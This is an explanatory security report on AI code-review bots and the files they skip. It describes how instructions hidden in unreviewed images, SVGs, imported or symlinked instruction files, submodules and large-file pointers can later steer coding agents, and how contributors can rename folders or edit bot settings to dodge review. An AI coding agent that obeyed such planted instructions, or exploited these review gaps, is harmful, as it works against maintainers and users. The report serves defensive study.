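# AI code-review bots and the repository files they do not read: the security problem

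## How AI code-review bots work and why they are a security concern

An AI code-review bot uses a language model to inspect a proposed change to software and post comments or a verdict on it. The change arrives as a pull request, a set of edits that somebody submits for review before they are merged into the project's repository (the store of its code, documents and other files). Traditionally, another programmer reviewed the edits, partly to catch mistakes and partly to keep out malicious code. Bots now do some of this work, and on some projects a bot's approval is enough for a change to be merged.

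AI code-review bots spread because there is more code to review than people can read. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts much of the world's code, counted 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the year to September 2026, according to *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, an article about GitHub's annual survey on the Japanese trade site @IT. More than 40% of the pull requests opened that September originated with coding agents, up from 17% in March. A coding agent is a language model with tools that reads a repository, writes code and may run commands at a developer's request. When the security company ArmorCode surveyed 200 senior security and technology leaders, 40% said their biggest problem in software security was the backlog of AI-written code that no person had reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026).

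Four products or product families come up repeatedly. GitHub Copilot code review is GitHub's own bot. GitHub reports in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that it accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site and that over 12,000 organisations run it on every pull request. Bugbot comes from Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor. By Cursor's own figures, it reviewed more than two million pull requests a month in January 2026 and "hundreds of thousands" a day by April (Kaplan, 2026, *Building a better Bugbot*; Zhao, *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*). CodeRabbit is a GitHub app that combines conventional code analysis with a language model. An undated outside estimate, in Sacra's *CodeRabbit vs. GitHub*, gives it more than 100,000 users. Claude-based review actions, such as claude-code-action, run Anthropic's Claude models inside a project's own automated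 jobs.

### One pull request, from submission to merge

Suppose a stranger wants to fix a date-handling bug in an open-source library. On a public repository, anyone with an account can usually copy the project, edit the copy and propose the changes in a pull request. The pull request compares the base branch, which is the existing code, with the proposed branch, which contains the contributor's changes. This one touches three files: a source file, a test and a new screenshot for the documentation.

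A project can set a review bot to run automatically. According to Cursor's documentation, *Bugbot*, the bot runs on every update to a pull request for all contributors to an enabled repository, including those outside the team. A stranger's text can therefore reach the model before anyone on the project has looked at it. Copilot reviews only on request unless the project turns on automatic review, and since August 2026 it can also review pull requests that other bots open (GitHub, 2026). One model may therefore write a change and another review it before a person opens the pull request.

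The bot first fetches the diff, the line-by-line record of what the pull request adds and removes. For the source file, the diff shows the old line, the new line and a few unchanged lines around them. The screenshot has no lines of text to compare, so the diff records only that a binary file changed. A reviewer who wants to see the picture has to open the file separately.

Bugbot and Copilot now look further beyond the diff than they once did. At launch, Bugbot followed a fixed procedure. It ran eight parallel passes over the diff, each with the material in a different order, then used a vote to drop any bug that only one pass had found and a second model to filter out false alarms. In autumn 2025, Cursor switched to a design in which the model reads the diff, calls tools and decides where to investigate further. Kaplan reports that this change brought the largest gains. Copilot has moved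 in the same direction and now explores the repository, reads linked issues and pull requests, and keeps a memory from one review to the next.

This kind of reviewer could in principle open the screenshot. Whether it does depends on the harness, the software that controls what the model sees, which tools it has and which rules apply to it. Many harnesses skip whole classes of file to save time and reduce noise. Qodo's *GitHub Copilot code review*, a competitor's summary of GitHub's documentation, lists dependency-management files, logs and SVG images among the files Copilot excludes.

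The harness then assembles a prompt, which typically contains the vendor's standing instructions, the project's own review rules, the pull request's title and description, the diff, earlier comments, and, later, any tool output. All of these inputs are limited. Bugbot, for example, cuts off each review rule at 30,000 characters and the combined rules at 100,000. On a second review, it reads only what has changed since the first, unless the team configures it otherwise.

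Much of that prompt comes from the contributor, including the description and the diff. The rules can also come from the contributor, because Copilot takes a repository's custom instructions from the proposed branch instead of the base branch. GitHub presents this as a convenience, since a team can test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets contributors edit the rules for reviewing their own changes.

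The model returns comments on specific lines, often with a severity label and a suggested fix, or it returns nothing. Copilot made no comments in 29% of its reviews, according to the latest figure GitHub has published. An empty review can mean that the change is clean, that the model missed a bug, or that the model never received the file.

Vendors have worked hard to reduce the number of bugs their bots miss. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how Copilot now sends each change to several AI reviewers and merges their findings. The cheapest tier uses four reviewers and a vote, while the most thorough uses eight reviewers across three models, plus another to check them. On GitHub's benchmark of 219 changes from open-source projects, at a budget of $3 per review, two models together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, against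 61.3% for the best setup with one model. The two models still missed about a third of the critical bugs, and adding reviewers can't help with material that none of them receives.

By default, the bots' reviews are mostly not binding. Copilot leaves a "Comment" review, which does not count towards any approvals a project requires before a merge. Bugbot posts a status on the pull request, but even if a team requires the check to run, its findings produce a "neutral" result that does not block the merge unless the team has configured it to.

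Some bots can now approve changes themselves. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced approvals that count towards the required number, just like a human reviewer's. They are in preview and off by default, administrators can restrict them to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels them. Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes a separate agent that can approve low-risk pull requests, and Greptile, another vendor, has a similar feature in beta for changes that its own bot scores five out of five. If a project requires one approval and accepts the bot's, a change can be merged without a person reading it.

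The date fix is approved and merged. The fix is correct, but merging it also adds the screenshot to the base branch, and every person or program that later works on the project gets a copy.

### Why text can act as an instruction

Prompt injection means planting text in material a model processes so that the model treats it as an instruction. It resembles an older problem with database queries. If a website builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor types in the search box, a visitor can type database commands that change what the query does. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which passes the search term separately so that the database treats it only as data.

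Language models have nothing equivalent, because they have no separate channel in which text is guaranteed not to act as instructions. A model receives one long sequence of tokens (fragments of words, encoded as numbers) and computes its output from all of them together. The harness can mark which text came from the vendor and which came from a stranger's file, and vendors train their models to give priority to the vendor's text. But the marks are more tokens in the same sequence, and the model learned the priority in training, so it may hold in the cases the training covered and fail in unusual ones.

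A review bot also cannot ignore everything in the files that looks like an instruction. For example, it should take into account a comment warning that a function must never run twice. The model has to identify legitimate instructions from their wording and position, and an attacker controls both.

Outsiders can write to many of the sources an agent reads. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists issue reports, pull request descriptions, comments, README files, other packages' changelogs, error messages and fetched web pages as places where an agent can pick up instructions.

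### Review bots, coding agents and static analysers

Conventional static analysers, which long predate language models, examine code without running it, using rules that people wrote in advance. GitHub's analyser, CodeQL, builds a model of the code and queries it for known patterns of vulnerability. A code comment claiming that the next line is safe does not affect those queries, because CodeQL does not interpret English prose. However, CodeQL finds only the patterns for which someone has written a query, in the languages it supports. Help Net Security reports that GitHub offers AI scanning alongside CodeQL to find flaws in business logic and to cover further languages such as PHP.

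A review bot is harder to distinguish from a coding agent, since both may use the same models and tools. Copilot's reviewer even runs in a temporary environment like the one its coding agent uses. In practice, a review bot looks at one pull request, usually before the merge, and gives an opinion, while a coding agent works in a full copy of the repository, often long after the merge. The agent opens whatever files seem useful for its task and then acts on what it found.

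OWASP notes that many developers let their agents act without asking for confirmation at each step, which gives the agents the developers' full permissions. Those permissions can include access to secrets (credentials such as API keys and database passwords), which projects often keep in a file named .env.

Vendors increasingly connect review bots to coding agents. Bugbot's Autofix feature starts a coding agent to fix the problems the reviewer found and pushes the changes to a branch. Copilot has a button that hands its review comments to a coding agent. GitHub treats its own coding agent like an outside contributor, so a person must approve automated workflows on the agent's pull requests before they run, because those workflows may have access to tokens and secrets. Administrators can now skip this approval, though GitHub acknowledged the risk when it introduced the option (*Optionally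 skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

### Three ways a review bot can fail

A review bot can approve content it never read. In the example above, the bot judged the code correctly but did not receive the screenshot. If the screenshot contains written instructions, they have no effect during the review, but a coding agent can open the file weeks later and follow them. A reviewer with better judgement would not have helped, because it would not have received the screenshot either.

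The industry's favourite quality measure also fails to account for skipped files. Cursor scores review bots by resolution rate, the share of reported bugs that the author has fixed by the time of the merge. Zhao puts Bugbot at 78%, CodeRabbit at 49% and Copilot at 47% on public repositories, with a language model judging each case. These figures call for some caution because they come from a vendor whose own bot ranks first, but the larger limitation is that a skipped file produces no reports and so cannot lower a bot's score.

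Persuasion attacks differ from attacks that rely on unread files because the review bot can see the dangerous content. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) reversed 150 historical fixes for publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, which restored each vulnerability. They submitted each reversed fix under 15 different cover stories, including a claim of prior approval, a fake bug fix and an appeal to outside authority. The harmful code was the same under every story, and the review agent could inspect all of it. An approval therefore means that the model either failed to recognise the vulnerability or was swayed by the description. Better models and better prompts can plausibly reduce both failures.

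An attacker may also want the bot's own access rather than its verdict. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* describes a workflow that copies text from a pull request into a prompt, sends the model's output straight to a command line, and runs with a token that carries permissions on the repository. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because an attacker can trick it into using authority that the attacker lacks. The attack can succeed while the bot is still running, so a maintainer who rejects the pull request an hour later may be too late.

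The rest of this report focuses on unread content and uses the other two failures mostly as comparisons. When content goes unread, the bot can work exactly as designed, assess everything it saw soundly, and still leave the attacker's text in the repository for a more powerful program to read.

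## Which files and content review bots leave unread

A review bot can leave content unread for several reasons, and changing a setting may fix only one of them. In the date-fix example, a rule might exclude images, the pull request might be too large for the bot, or the model might receive only the screenshot's filename or only part of the image.

### Four ways content goes unread

Exclusion rules are usually path filters, patterns that set which files a bot includes or skips. CodeRabbit's `**/*.png` filter, for example, covers PNG images in every folder. According to CodeRabbit's *Path-based review instructions*, skipped files do not appear in the bot's summary, although GitHub can still show them in the pull request's file list. Any patterns a team adds also limit which files CodeRabbit downloads when it copies the repository, so a reviewer that explores the repository may be unable to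 open an excluded file.

A size limit can keep an entire pull request from being reviewed. Until August 2026, Copilot could not review a pull request with more than 300 files or 20,000 lines, so a small malicious edit inside a bulk update would have escaped its review. GitHub has since dropped the limit, but a model can take in only so much text at once, so Copilot may not read every line of a larger pull request. CodeRabbit's command-line tool returns an error when a request is too large, so the developer knows that the review didn't happen. The error message, which CodeRabbit (2026) made clearer in September, advises the user to narrow the review.

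A bot can also receive only a file's name, as when it relies on the diff for a binary file such as the screenshot. Some harnesses also split a large diff into pieces and give the model each piece with a list of the other files in the pull request. The model can then mention the new screenshot in its summary without having seen the picture, and a maintainer could easily assume from this that the bot had checked it.

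The problem is harder to notice when a bot decodes only part of a file. A Jupyter notebook, popular with data scientists, combines code, notes and saved output in one text file and stores charts as long strings of encoded characters. A bot may read the code and notes but receive the chart's characters without decoding them into a picture.

A length limit can also leave plain text unread. Copilot's reviewer used to read only the first 4,000 characters of a custom instruction file, which tells Copilot how to work on a team's project. GitHub noted in older documentation that the limit did not apply to Copilot Chat or the cloud coding agent, so the agent could follow guidance that the reviewer had not loaded. The limit applied to the file as guidance for the review, so if a pull request edited the file, the reviewer could still have seen later lines in the diff. GitHub (2026) removed the limit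 in June.

### The present defaults

The table compares CodeRabbit's default list of skipped files as of May 2026 with Copilot's as of August. A lock file records the exact version of every package a project uses, and minified code is code compressed to load faster. GitHub describes its list as examples, so Copilot may also skip file types that the list doesn't name. The table doesn't apply to Bugbot, Google's Gemini Code Assist or the open-source PR-Agent, which have their own rules.

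| File type | CodeRabbit (May 2026) | GitHub Copilot (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| PNG, JPEG and similar images | Skips | Not named |
| SVG images | Skips | Skips |
| Lock files | Skips | Skips |
| Generated code | Skips folders such as generated, gen and dist; by October, also bundles with a hash in the filename | Skips folders such as generated, dist and out |
| Minified code | Skips | Skips |
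| Notebooks (.ipynb) | Not on the list | Not named, apart from an HTML version |
| PDFs | Skips | Not named |
| Logs | Skips | Skips |
| Dependency manifests and build scripts | Common ones not on the list | Skips many, including package.json, requirements.txt and build.gradle |

Ghostcommit, an attack that placed instructions in an image, drew attention to CodeRabbit's exclusion of PNG files in July 2026. CodeRabbit probably still excludes them. Its October documentation still lists binaries among the files it filters out, and its release notes from late July to late October announce no change for images. However, the release notes may be incomplete, because they also don't mention the filter patterns for bundles with a hash in the filename, which CodeRabbit added between May and October. Either CodeRabbit added those patterns before late July or it changes some defaults without an announcement.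 A team can check whether the bot reads its images by testing it on a real pull request.

CodeRabbit's list also covers Word documents, spreadsheets, CSV data, archives and fonts. A team can bring a file type back into review only by copying the exact default pattern without the exclamation mark that makes it an exclusion. A broad pattern such as `src/**` does not override the defaults, so images in `src` are still skipped. On Azure DevOps, Microsoft's code-hosting service, even the exact pattern doesn't take full effect, because two stages of the review apply the defaults directly. CodeRabbit's extension for the VS Code editor uses a shorter list, so it may read a file on a developer's machine that CodeRabbit skips in the pull request.

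Copilot's list excludes fewer types of images and documents but more of the files that affect how a project is built. In its overview of the product, GitHub gives the example of package.json, the manifest that lists the packages a JavaScript project needs. The longer list adds Python's requirements.txt, Gradle build scripts, and the configuration files for several JavaScript tools. It also excludes everything in folders named vendor, where projects often keep copies of other people's code, and most things in folders named bin.

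Another vendor, Bito, excludes plain text that most people would expect a reviewer to read. Its agent skips files ending in .md, .json, .yml, .xml and .properties by default, according to *Excluding files, folders, or branches with filters*. The .md pattern covers ordinary documentation but also AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which coding agents load for instructions on how to work in a repository. By contrast, GitHub lists CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and REVIEW.md among the files from which Copilot's reviewer takes instructions.

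Copilot used to leave some files unread because it did not support their programming language, but this problem has largely gone. In a 2025 thread on GitHub's community forum, *Github Copilot code review doesn't review most files*, users complained that it skipped code in C#, Kotlin, Swift and Svelte, some of which it did not support at the time. GitHub now says Copilot reviews code in any language.

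Teams also add their own exclusions, sometimes from a vendor's template. CodeRabbit publishes a sample configuration for documentation sites that excludes the whole .github folder, along with images and lock files, which the defaults already excluded in May. On GitHub, the .github folder usually contains the project's automated workflows, and Copilot looks there for custom instructions. A team that copies the sample unedited turns off CodeRabbit's review of changes to those workflows and instructions.

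Organisations also exclude files to keep them confidential. GitHub lets administrators list paths that Copilot must not use, and Copilot's reviewer has applied those lists since June 2026. The Copilot app and command-line tool began applying them in September, according to GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026). In August, GitHub still noted that the lists had no effect in the agent mode of Copilot Chat in VS Code and other editors. An administrator who excluded a folder to protect it could therefore have stopped the reviewer, but not a developer's agent, from reading it.

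### Why vendors skip files

CodeRabbit says it excludes irrelevant files to keep reviews focused and fast. Cost is another reason to skip files. The charge for a Copilot review depends partly on how many tokens the model processes. When a customer with on-demand billing reaches its plan's limit, CodeRabbit shows the number of billable files before starting a paid review. Lock files can run to thousands of lines, and adding one package can change hundreds of them. Reading lock files on every pull request would add noticeably to the bill and usually find no problems.

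Skipping files also reduces useless comments. A model can find plenty to criticise in generated code, but nobody fixes it by hand because the next build overwrites it. Developers who get many such comments soon stop reading the bot's comments and may miss one about a real bug.

Images and PDFs are also hard for review bots to comment on, because the bots attach comments to lines in the diff and a binary file has no lines. A bot could describe a problem with an image in its general summary, but it can't point to the fault and suggest a replacement in the usual way. CodeRabbit and Copilot both skip SVG files too, even though these are images written as text and appear in a diff line by line. GitHub lists them as excluded without giving a reason, and CodeRabbit groups them with PNG and JPEG images.

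All these reasons hold only if the skipped files are inert, meaning that nothing runs them or acts on their contents. If that were true, skipping a file would at worst let through an ugly picture or an untidy log.

### Lock files as a test of the assumption

Lock files show that the assumption was already wrong before coding agents existed. A project's manifest might allow any recent version of a date library. The package manager, which downloads dependencies, chooses a version and records it in the lock file. In npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, an entry usually contains the exact version, the download address, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the package's contents. Later installations follow the lock file, so every developer gets the same code.

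A malicious contributor can edit one entry in the lock file so that the address leads to a tampered copy of the library and the hash matches that copy. The package manager's check then passes because it compares the download with the hash the attacker supplied. The manifest and the project's own source code stay the same. The tampered library runs on the machine of anyone who installs the project and uses it.

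This attack does not involve a language model. It works against bots that skip lock files, and it worked against human reviewers for much the same reason. People rarely read thousands of machine-generated lines, and GitHub collapses many lock files in its view of a pull request.

Vendors can reasonably argue that specialised tools suit lock files better than a language model does. A short script can check that every download address belongs to the expected package registry more cheaply and reliably than a model can. But the team has to have such a script, and a general vulnerability scanner may not replace it. CodeRabbit, for example, can run OSV-Scanner, which looks for packages with known vulnerabilities. If a redirected entry keeps the name and version number of a harmless package, a lookup by name and version would probably find nothing wrong.

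By default, CodeRabbit skips the lock file but reads package.json, so it can flag a new dependency listed there. Copilot skips both files, so it can approve code that uses a new package without examining the change that added the package.

Several other files on Copilot's list contain code or commands that run during ordinary development. A Gradle build script runs when somebody builds the project. The Jest testing tool runs the JavaScript in jest.config.js when somebody starts the tests, and package.json can define commands that npm runs during installation. A malicious line in any of these files would do damage without a coding agent. The files are short and readable, so a person who looks through the pull request has a fair chance of noticing the line, but nobody checks them if the project relies on Copilot's approval alone.

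Coding agents further weaken the assumption that unread files are harmless. An ordinary program would not treat a sentence in a PDF, log or screenshot as a command, but a coding agent might, so these file types are no longer safe to skip.

### What a contributor can change

A contributor can influence what the bot skips without changing any settings, because path filters match file and folder names, which the contributor chooses. Both products skip files in a folder called generated, whether or not a machine generated them. CodeRabbit's newer patterns for bundles also rely on the filename, which must contain a segment of exactly eight characters. CodeRabbit warns that a hand-written file whose name happens to fit would also be skipped, and an attacker could choose such a name on purpose. The attacker loses nothing by trying, though an odd folder name might make a human reviewer suspicious.

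Settings files offer an attacker more control. CodeRabbit reads its settings, including path filters, from a file in the repository called .coderabbit.yaml, which a pull request can edit. In the standard mode, CodeRabbit can take this file from the contributor's proposed branch. CodeRabbit's *Repository settings* mentions trust checks and protections against forks (a contributor's own copies of the repository) and external contributors, so changing the settings this way should be harder for a stranger than for a team member. It remains a concern if an attacker has taken over a team member's account.

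CodeRabbit recently added a setting that lets administrators close this route by choosing which branch supplies the configuration file. Releasebot's *CodeRabbit Release Notes* (2026) dates the setting to 11 November. If administrators choose the default branch, a trusted contributor's deliberate edits to the configuration still take effect unless they turn off a further option. If they name a separate branch, edits in the pull request have no effect. The setting is available only for repositories on GitHub's cloud service. If the chosen branch disappears or its file becomes invalid, CodeRabbit returns to the standard mode and posts a warning.

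Administrators can also use CodeRabbit's global overrides to impose settings on every repository, and these take precedence over the repository's own configuration file. For lists, however, CodeRabbit merges the two sources and keeps any entry that appears only in the repository. CodeRabbit also says that if one pattern includes a file and another excludes it, the file is excluded. These rules suggest that a repository could still exclude images from review even if an administrator's override includes them, so it is worth testing an override before relying on it for this purpose.

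Copilot's confidentiality exclusions are harder for a contributor to change, because administrators set them outside the repository's files. A contributor can change its custom instructions more easily, because Copilot reads them from the proposed branch, although according to GitHub's older documentation, Copilot used the base branch. Editing these instructions still doesn't let a contributor add a pattern to GitHub's built-in list.

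A file called .gitattributes may also hide changes from a bot. It can mark certain paths as generated, which makes GitHub collapse them for human readers, or tell Git to treat a text file as binary, which removes its lines from the diff that Git produces. A bot that relies on that diff would see that the file had changed but not how, unless it also opened the file directly.

Bots may also miss files added after they stop reviewing a pull request. Copilot reviews a pull request once unless the project has configured it to review every update or somebody asks for another review. CodeRabbit reviews each update but by default pauses after five reviewed commits (saved sets of changes). CodeRabbit's automatic approvals require a review of the latest commit, and a new commit cancels an approval from Copilot. Ordinary comments have no such protection, so a clean review can still be at the top of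 a pull request that has since changed.

Some projects configure CodeRabbit to skip any pull request with a certain keyword in its title, such as a label for unfinished work. Because contributors write the titles, they could use the keyword to avoid review. CodeRabbit has no such keywords by default, so this affects only projects that have added them.

### Whether the bot reports what it skipped

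CodeRabbit's ignored-files summary lists every file that a default rule skipped, but it isn't clear that every team sees it. According to CodeRabbit's configuration reference, the setting that posts skipped files is on by default, while the one that posts ignored files and further review details is off. A maintainer who wants the complete list should have both settings on.

A review's overall status can also be misleading. On GitLab, Bitbucket and Azure DevOps, CodeRabbit marks a commit as pending during the review and successful afterward, even if it skipped the review or hit a usage limit. On GitHub, such reviews have appeared as skipped or neutral since a change in October. Neither status blocks a merge there, even if the project requires the check. By default, a review that stops because of an error doesn't block the merge either, though a team can change that setting.

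Copilot uses GitHub Actions, the service that runs a project's automated jobs, to gather context from the wider repository. If GitHub Actions is unavailable, Copilot still posts a review, but without that context.

In the 2025 forum thread, the original poster quoted a message in which Copilot reported reviewing 5 of 15 changed files. The unread files contained C# code, and the stated reason for skipping them was "Evaluated as low risk". The maintainer could tell from this message that files had been skipped, but such counts were not always reliable. Another user found a review in which Copilot reported reading one of two files, although its comments described changes in both.

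## What coding agents read later, and the gap between the two

A file that a review bot skipped can mislead a coding agent only if the agent later reads it. Agents load some files at the start of every session, follow references from those files to others, and open more as they work.

### Instruction files

Instruction files save developers from repeating guidance, such as how to run the tests or where the database code is, in every session. Several agents support AGENTS.md, a plain-text format with no required structure. The table shows what four agents load. It is based on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Cursor's *Rules*, OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* for Codex, and GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025).

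| Agent | Loads at the start | Loads during the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md in the working folder and the folders above it, or AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md; general rules in .claude/rules | CLAUDE.md in subfolders; rules for particular files |
| Cursor | Rules marked "always apply"; AGENTS.md in the project's top folder | Rules that match a file in use or that the agent judges relevant; AGENTS.md in subfolders |
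| Codex | At most one instruction file per folder, from the project's top folder down to the working folder | No further instruction files |
| Copilot coding agent | .github/copilot-instructions.md, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md | Instructions for particular files; AGENTS.md in subfolders |

A pull request can add or edit any of these files. OWASP warns that they "silently steer every future generation" and that an agent can also change them.

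Contributors choose where to put a new instruction file, and the location affects its priority. In Cursor and Codex, guidance in a subfolder takes precedence over guidance higher up, so a new file in a subfolder can override the team's main one for work there. Codex also looks for a file named AGENTS.override.md, which replaces the AGENTS.md in the same folder. A team that watches only for edits to AGENTS.md would miss the replacement.

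Vendors give instruction files different amounts of authority. Cursor calls its rules "system-level instructions" and puts them at the start of what the model reads. When rules conflict, an administrator's team-wide rules take precedence, then the project's, then the developer's own. A project rule added in a pull request can therefore override a preference the developer set for all their work.

Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, after the system prompt that contains the vendor's standing instructions. Anthropic describes the file as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee that Claude will follow it. But the file arrives in the same role as the developer's own requests, which gives repository text a better position than a web page or command output would have. When a long session fills the model's context window, Claude Code condenses the conversation and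 rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, so the guidance remains.

By convention, a developer's explicit request overrides AGENTS.md. An attacker can avoid contradicting the request by using the file to add a step to the task. The extra step looks normal because instruction files exist partly to add steps. For example, one of OpenAI's sample instruction files has Codex run a code check before it opens a pull request.

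### Referenced files, opened files and images

An instruction file can import other files. In CLAUDE.md, this takes an @ sign before the file's path, and Claude Code loads both files together. The imported file can import another, up to four hops away. Claude Code asks the developer before it first loads imports from outside the working folder, because somebody else may have committed them to a shared project. Anthropic doesn't mention it asking about imports from inside the folder. So a pull request could add a line to CLAUDE.md that imports a text file from a folder called "generated". A bot that skips that folder would see only the path, while Claude Code would load the text at the start of every session.

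A reference in ordinary prose is less reliable, because Claude might not follow an instruction in CLAUDE.md to open another file. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that the academic ASSET Research Group put instructions in an image, referred to the image in AGENTS.md, and got a coding agent to follow the instructions during a later task.

Agents also find files that nothing has pointed them to. An agent fixing a bug typically searches the repository for a function's name, opens the files that contain it, runs the tests and reads the results. It usually sees whole files or long stretches of them, while a reviewer may have seen only the changed lines. An agent can also receive a file's text without opening the file, for example when a failing test prints a data file in its output.

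An agent can see images only if its model is multimodal, meaning it accepts pictures as well as text. Developers use this to show an agent a page design or an on-screen error. When the agent opens a PNG, the harness decodes it and passes the picture to the model, which can read any writing in it. With a text-only model, the agent learns little more than the filename.

### The definition of the reading gap

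Let P be the content that a pull request adds, R the content that the reviewer's model received in decoded form, and A the content that a later agent session received in decoded form. The reading gap, G, is the part of P that is in A and not in R:

G = (P ∩ A) − R

The symbol ∩ picks out what P and A have in common, and the minus sign removes whatever the reviewer received.

These sets contain parts of files, such as a function, a paragraph or a picture. "Decoded" means in a form the model can interpret. Reading only a PNG's filename, or the encoded characters of a chart in a notebook, does not put the image in R. If several people and bots review the change, R includes everything at least one of them read.

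The definition depends only on what the reviewer received. If a model received a malicious line but did not flag it, the line is in R, so it is outside the gap. A late commit can be in the gap even if it contains only ordinary code, because a bot that reviewed an earlier version never received it.

The gap is specific to one review and one agent session. Nobody knows at merge time what future sessions will read, so a maintainer can calculate only the gap's upper bound, P − R, which is the part of the pull request the bot did not read. Most of that part will usually be harmless, since ordinary pull requests include many logos and lock files that contain no instructions.

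### A worked example

Suppose the contributor of the date fix submits a larger version with five files: the source code, an edit to AGENTS.md, a screenshot of the date settings, a lock file and an SVG diagram. The review bot reads the source code and AGENTS.md but skips images and lock files. The edit to AGENTS.md adds a sentence explaining that the screenshot shows how the project formats dates.

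A month after the merge, a developer asks a coding agent to write a help page about dates. The harness loads AGENTS.md. The agent then opens the source code, looks at the screenshot, and reads the diagram as text to reuse its labels. It has no reason to open the lock file.

| File | What the reviewer received | What the agent received | In the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dates.js | Changed lines | The same lines, with the rest of the file | No |
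| AGENTS.md | Changed lines | The same lines, with the rest of the file | No |
| settings.png | Filename | Picture | Yes |
| package-lock.json | Filename | Nothing | No |
| diagram.svg | Filename | Text | Yes |

P contains material from all five files, R contains the changes to two of them, and A contains material from four. The gap is the screenshot and the diagram. The reviewer also did not see the unchanged parts of dates.js and AGENTS.md, but they are not in P because the pull request did not add them.

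The lock file is outside the gap even though nobody reviewed it. As the previous section described, it could still direct the package manager to a tampered library, so a pull request can be unsafe even when the gap is empty.

The gap can change from one session to the next, even when the review is the same. If a developer asks the agent to resolve a merge conflict in the lock file, the agent will probably open the file, which adds its new entries to the gap. If the agent uses a text-only model, the gap no longer includes the screenshot, because the model can't read images.

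If Bito were the reviewer, it would also miss the edit to AGENTS.md, because its default filter skips files ending in .md. That would be more serious than missing the picture. The harness loads AGENTS.md as guidance, so the attack would no longer depend on the agent deciding to open a file.

### Parser differentials and attacks on the reviewer

A parser differential occurs when two programs interpret the same bytes differently. For example, a JSON file can contain the same key twice, and some programs use the first value while others use the last. A security scanner and the application it protects could both read the whole file and end up with different settings.

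A CLAUDE.md file can contain HTML comments, which a web browser does not display. Anthropic recommends them for notes to human maintainers. Claude Code removes most of these comments when it loads the file as instructions, but Claude can see them if it opens the file with its reading tool. A reviewer that reads a comment in the diff therefore cannot tell from the file alone whether a later session will receive it.

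In a reading gap, the reviewer receives no decoded version of the file, so sending it the file closes the gap. In a parser differential, the reviewer already has the file, and the solution is to make both programs decode it the same way. An SVG can present either problem. If the bot skips the SVG and the agent reads it, the result is a reading gap. If the bot reads the SVG's text and the agent processes the rendered image, the result can be a parser differential, because the same bytes may give them different content.

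Prompt injection of the reviewer requires the planted text to be in R, while text in the reading gap is by definition outside R. A single pull request could use both, with a description written to sway the reviewer and an image containing instructions for the agent.

### Hard cases

Some pull requests add a short reference that gives the agent access to much more content. That content belongs to P only if the pull request brings it into the project, either by adding it directly or by adding a fingerprint that determines exactly what it will be.

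A symbolic link is a file that contains the path of another file. A program that opens the link receives the other file's content, but the diff shows only the path. Suppose a pull request adds a text file to a folder called `generated` and turns CLAUDE.md into a link to that file. The review bot reads the path but skips the text file, which the coding agent then loads as instructions.

If the link points to a file that was already in the project, the pull request adds only the path, so there is no gap. The change can still be dangerous because it turns an ordinary document into an instruction file, but a reviewer can see the path and check the document.

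Symbolic links can also lead outside the project. According to Anthropic's documentation in July 2026, Claude Code followed symbolic links in its rules folder normally. It now asks for approval before loading rules through a link that leads outside the working folder. Symbolic links can also create a parser differential between two developers' computers, because Git on Windows may save a link as an ordinary text file containing the path. An agent there would receive only that line, while an agent on a Mac would receive the full instructions.

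A submodule is another repository that a project includes by reference. The diff identifies one commit in that repository by a long string of letters and digits, which Git calculates from the commit's contents. Different contents would produce a different string, so the pull request determines exactly which files will arrive, and those files belong to P even though none of their text appears in the diff. A one-line update to a submodule can bring in thousands of files, possibly including instruction files. These files enter the gap if the reviewer saw only the identifier and the agent later reads them. Git does not download submodules by default when someone clones a repository, so some agents will never receive them.

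Large-file pointers work similarly. Git LFS, an extension for storing large files, keeps the real file on a server and puts a pointer in the repository, a few lines of text that include a hash of the file. A bot that reads only the pointer can appear to have reviewed the whole file. On a developer's machine with the extension installed, Git replaces the pointer with the real file, and an agent can open it. The hash determines the content, so the real file belongs to P and can be in the gap.

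An outside web page can change after a reviewer approves a link to it. Suppose AGENTS.md links to a style guide on a contributor's website. The reviewer follows the link and finds nothing wrong, but the contributor rewrites the page a week after the merge. An agent that then fetches the page receives text that was never part of the pull request, so the definition excludes it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. More thorough review cannot prevent it, but the team can copy the guide into the repository or stop the agent from fetching the page.

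A wider definition could include everything a pull request leads an agent to read. It would cover the rewritten page, but it would also combine problems that need different solutions. A bot can in principle fetch and read a submodule or large file before the merge, but nobody can review text that has not been written yet.

### The delay between merge and effect

Planted text can remain in a repository for months before an agent reads it. Claude Code loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md only after Claude reads or edits another file there, so text planted in that file may have no effect until somebody works in that subfolder. A developer who lists the loaded instructions at the start of a session will not see the file. The person who triggers it may never have heard of the pull request that added the text, and the contributor who wrote it may have deleted their account.

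Agents can also start reading more of a repository after the merge. In July 2026, Claude Code did not load AGENTS.md unless a CLAUDE.md imported it or linked to it. According to *Claude Code Memory*, a page on a developer's personal website, on 18 September Claude Code began using AGENTS.md when no CLAUDE.md exists. An AGENTS.md that a project merged in the spring for another agent could therefore start guiding Claude Code in the autumn without a new pull request. Similarly, old images could start guiding an agent that switches from a text-only model to a multimodal one.

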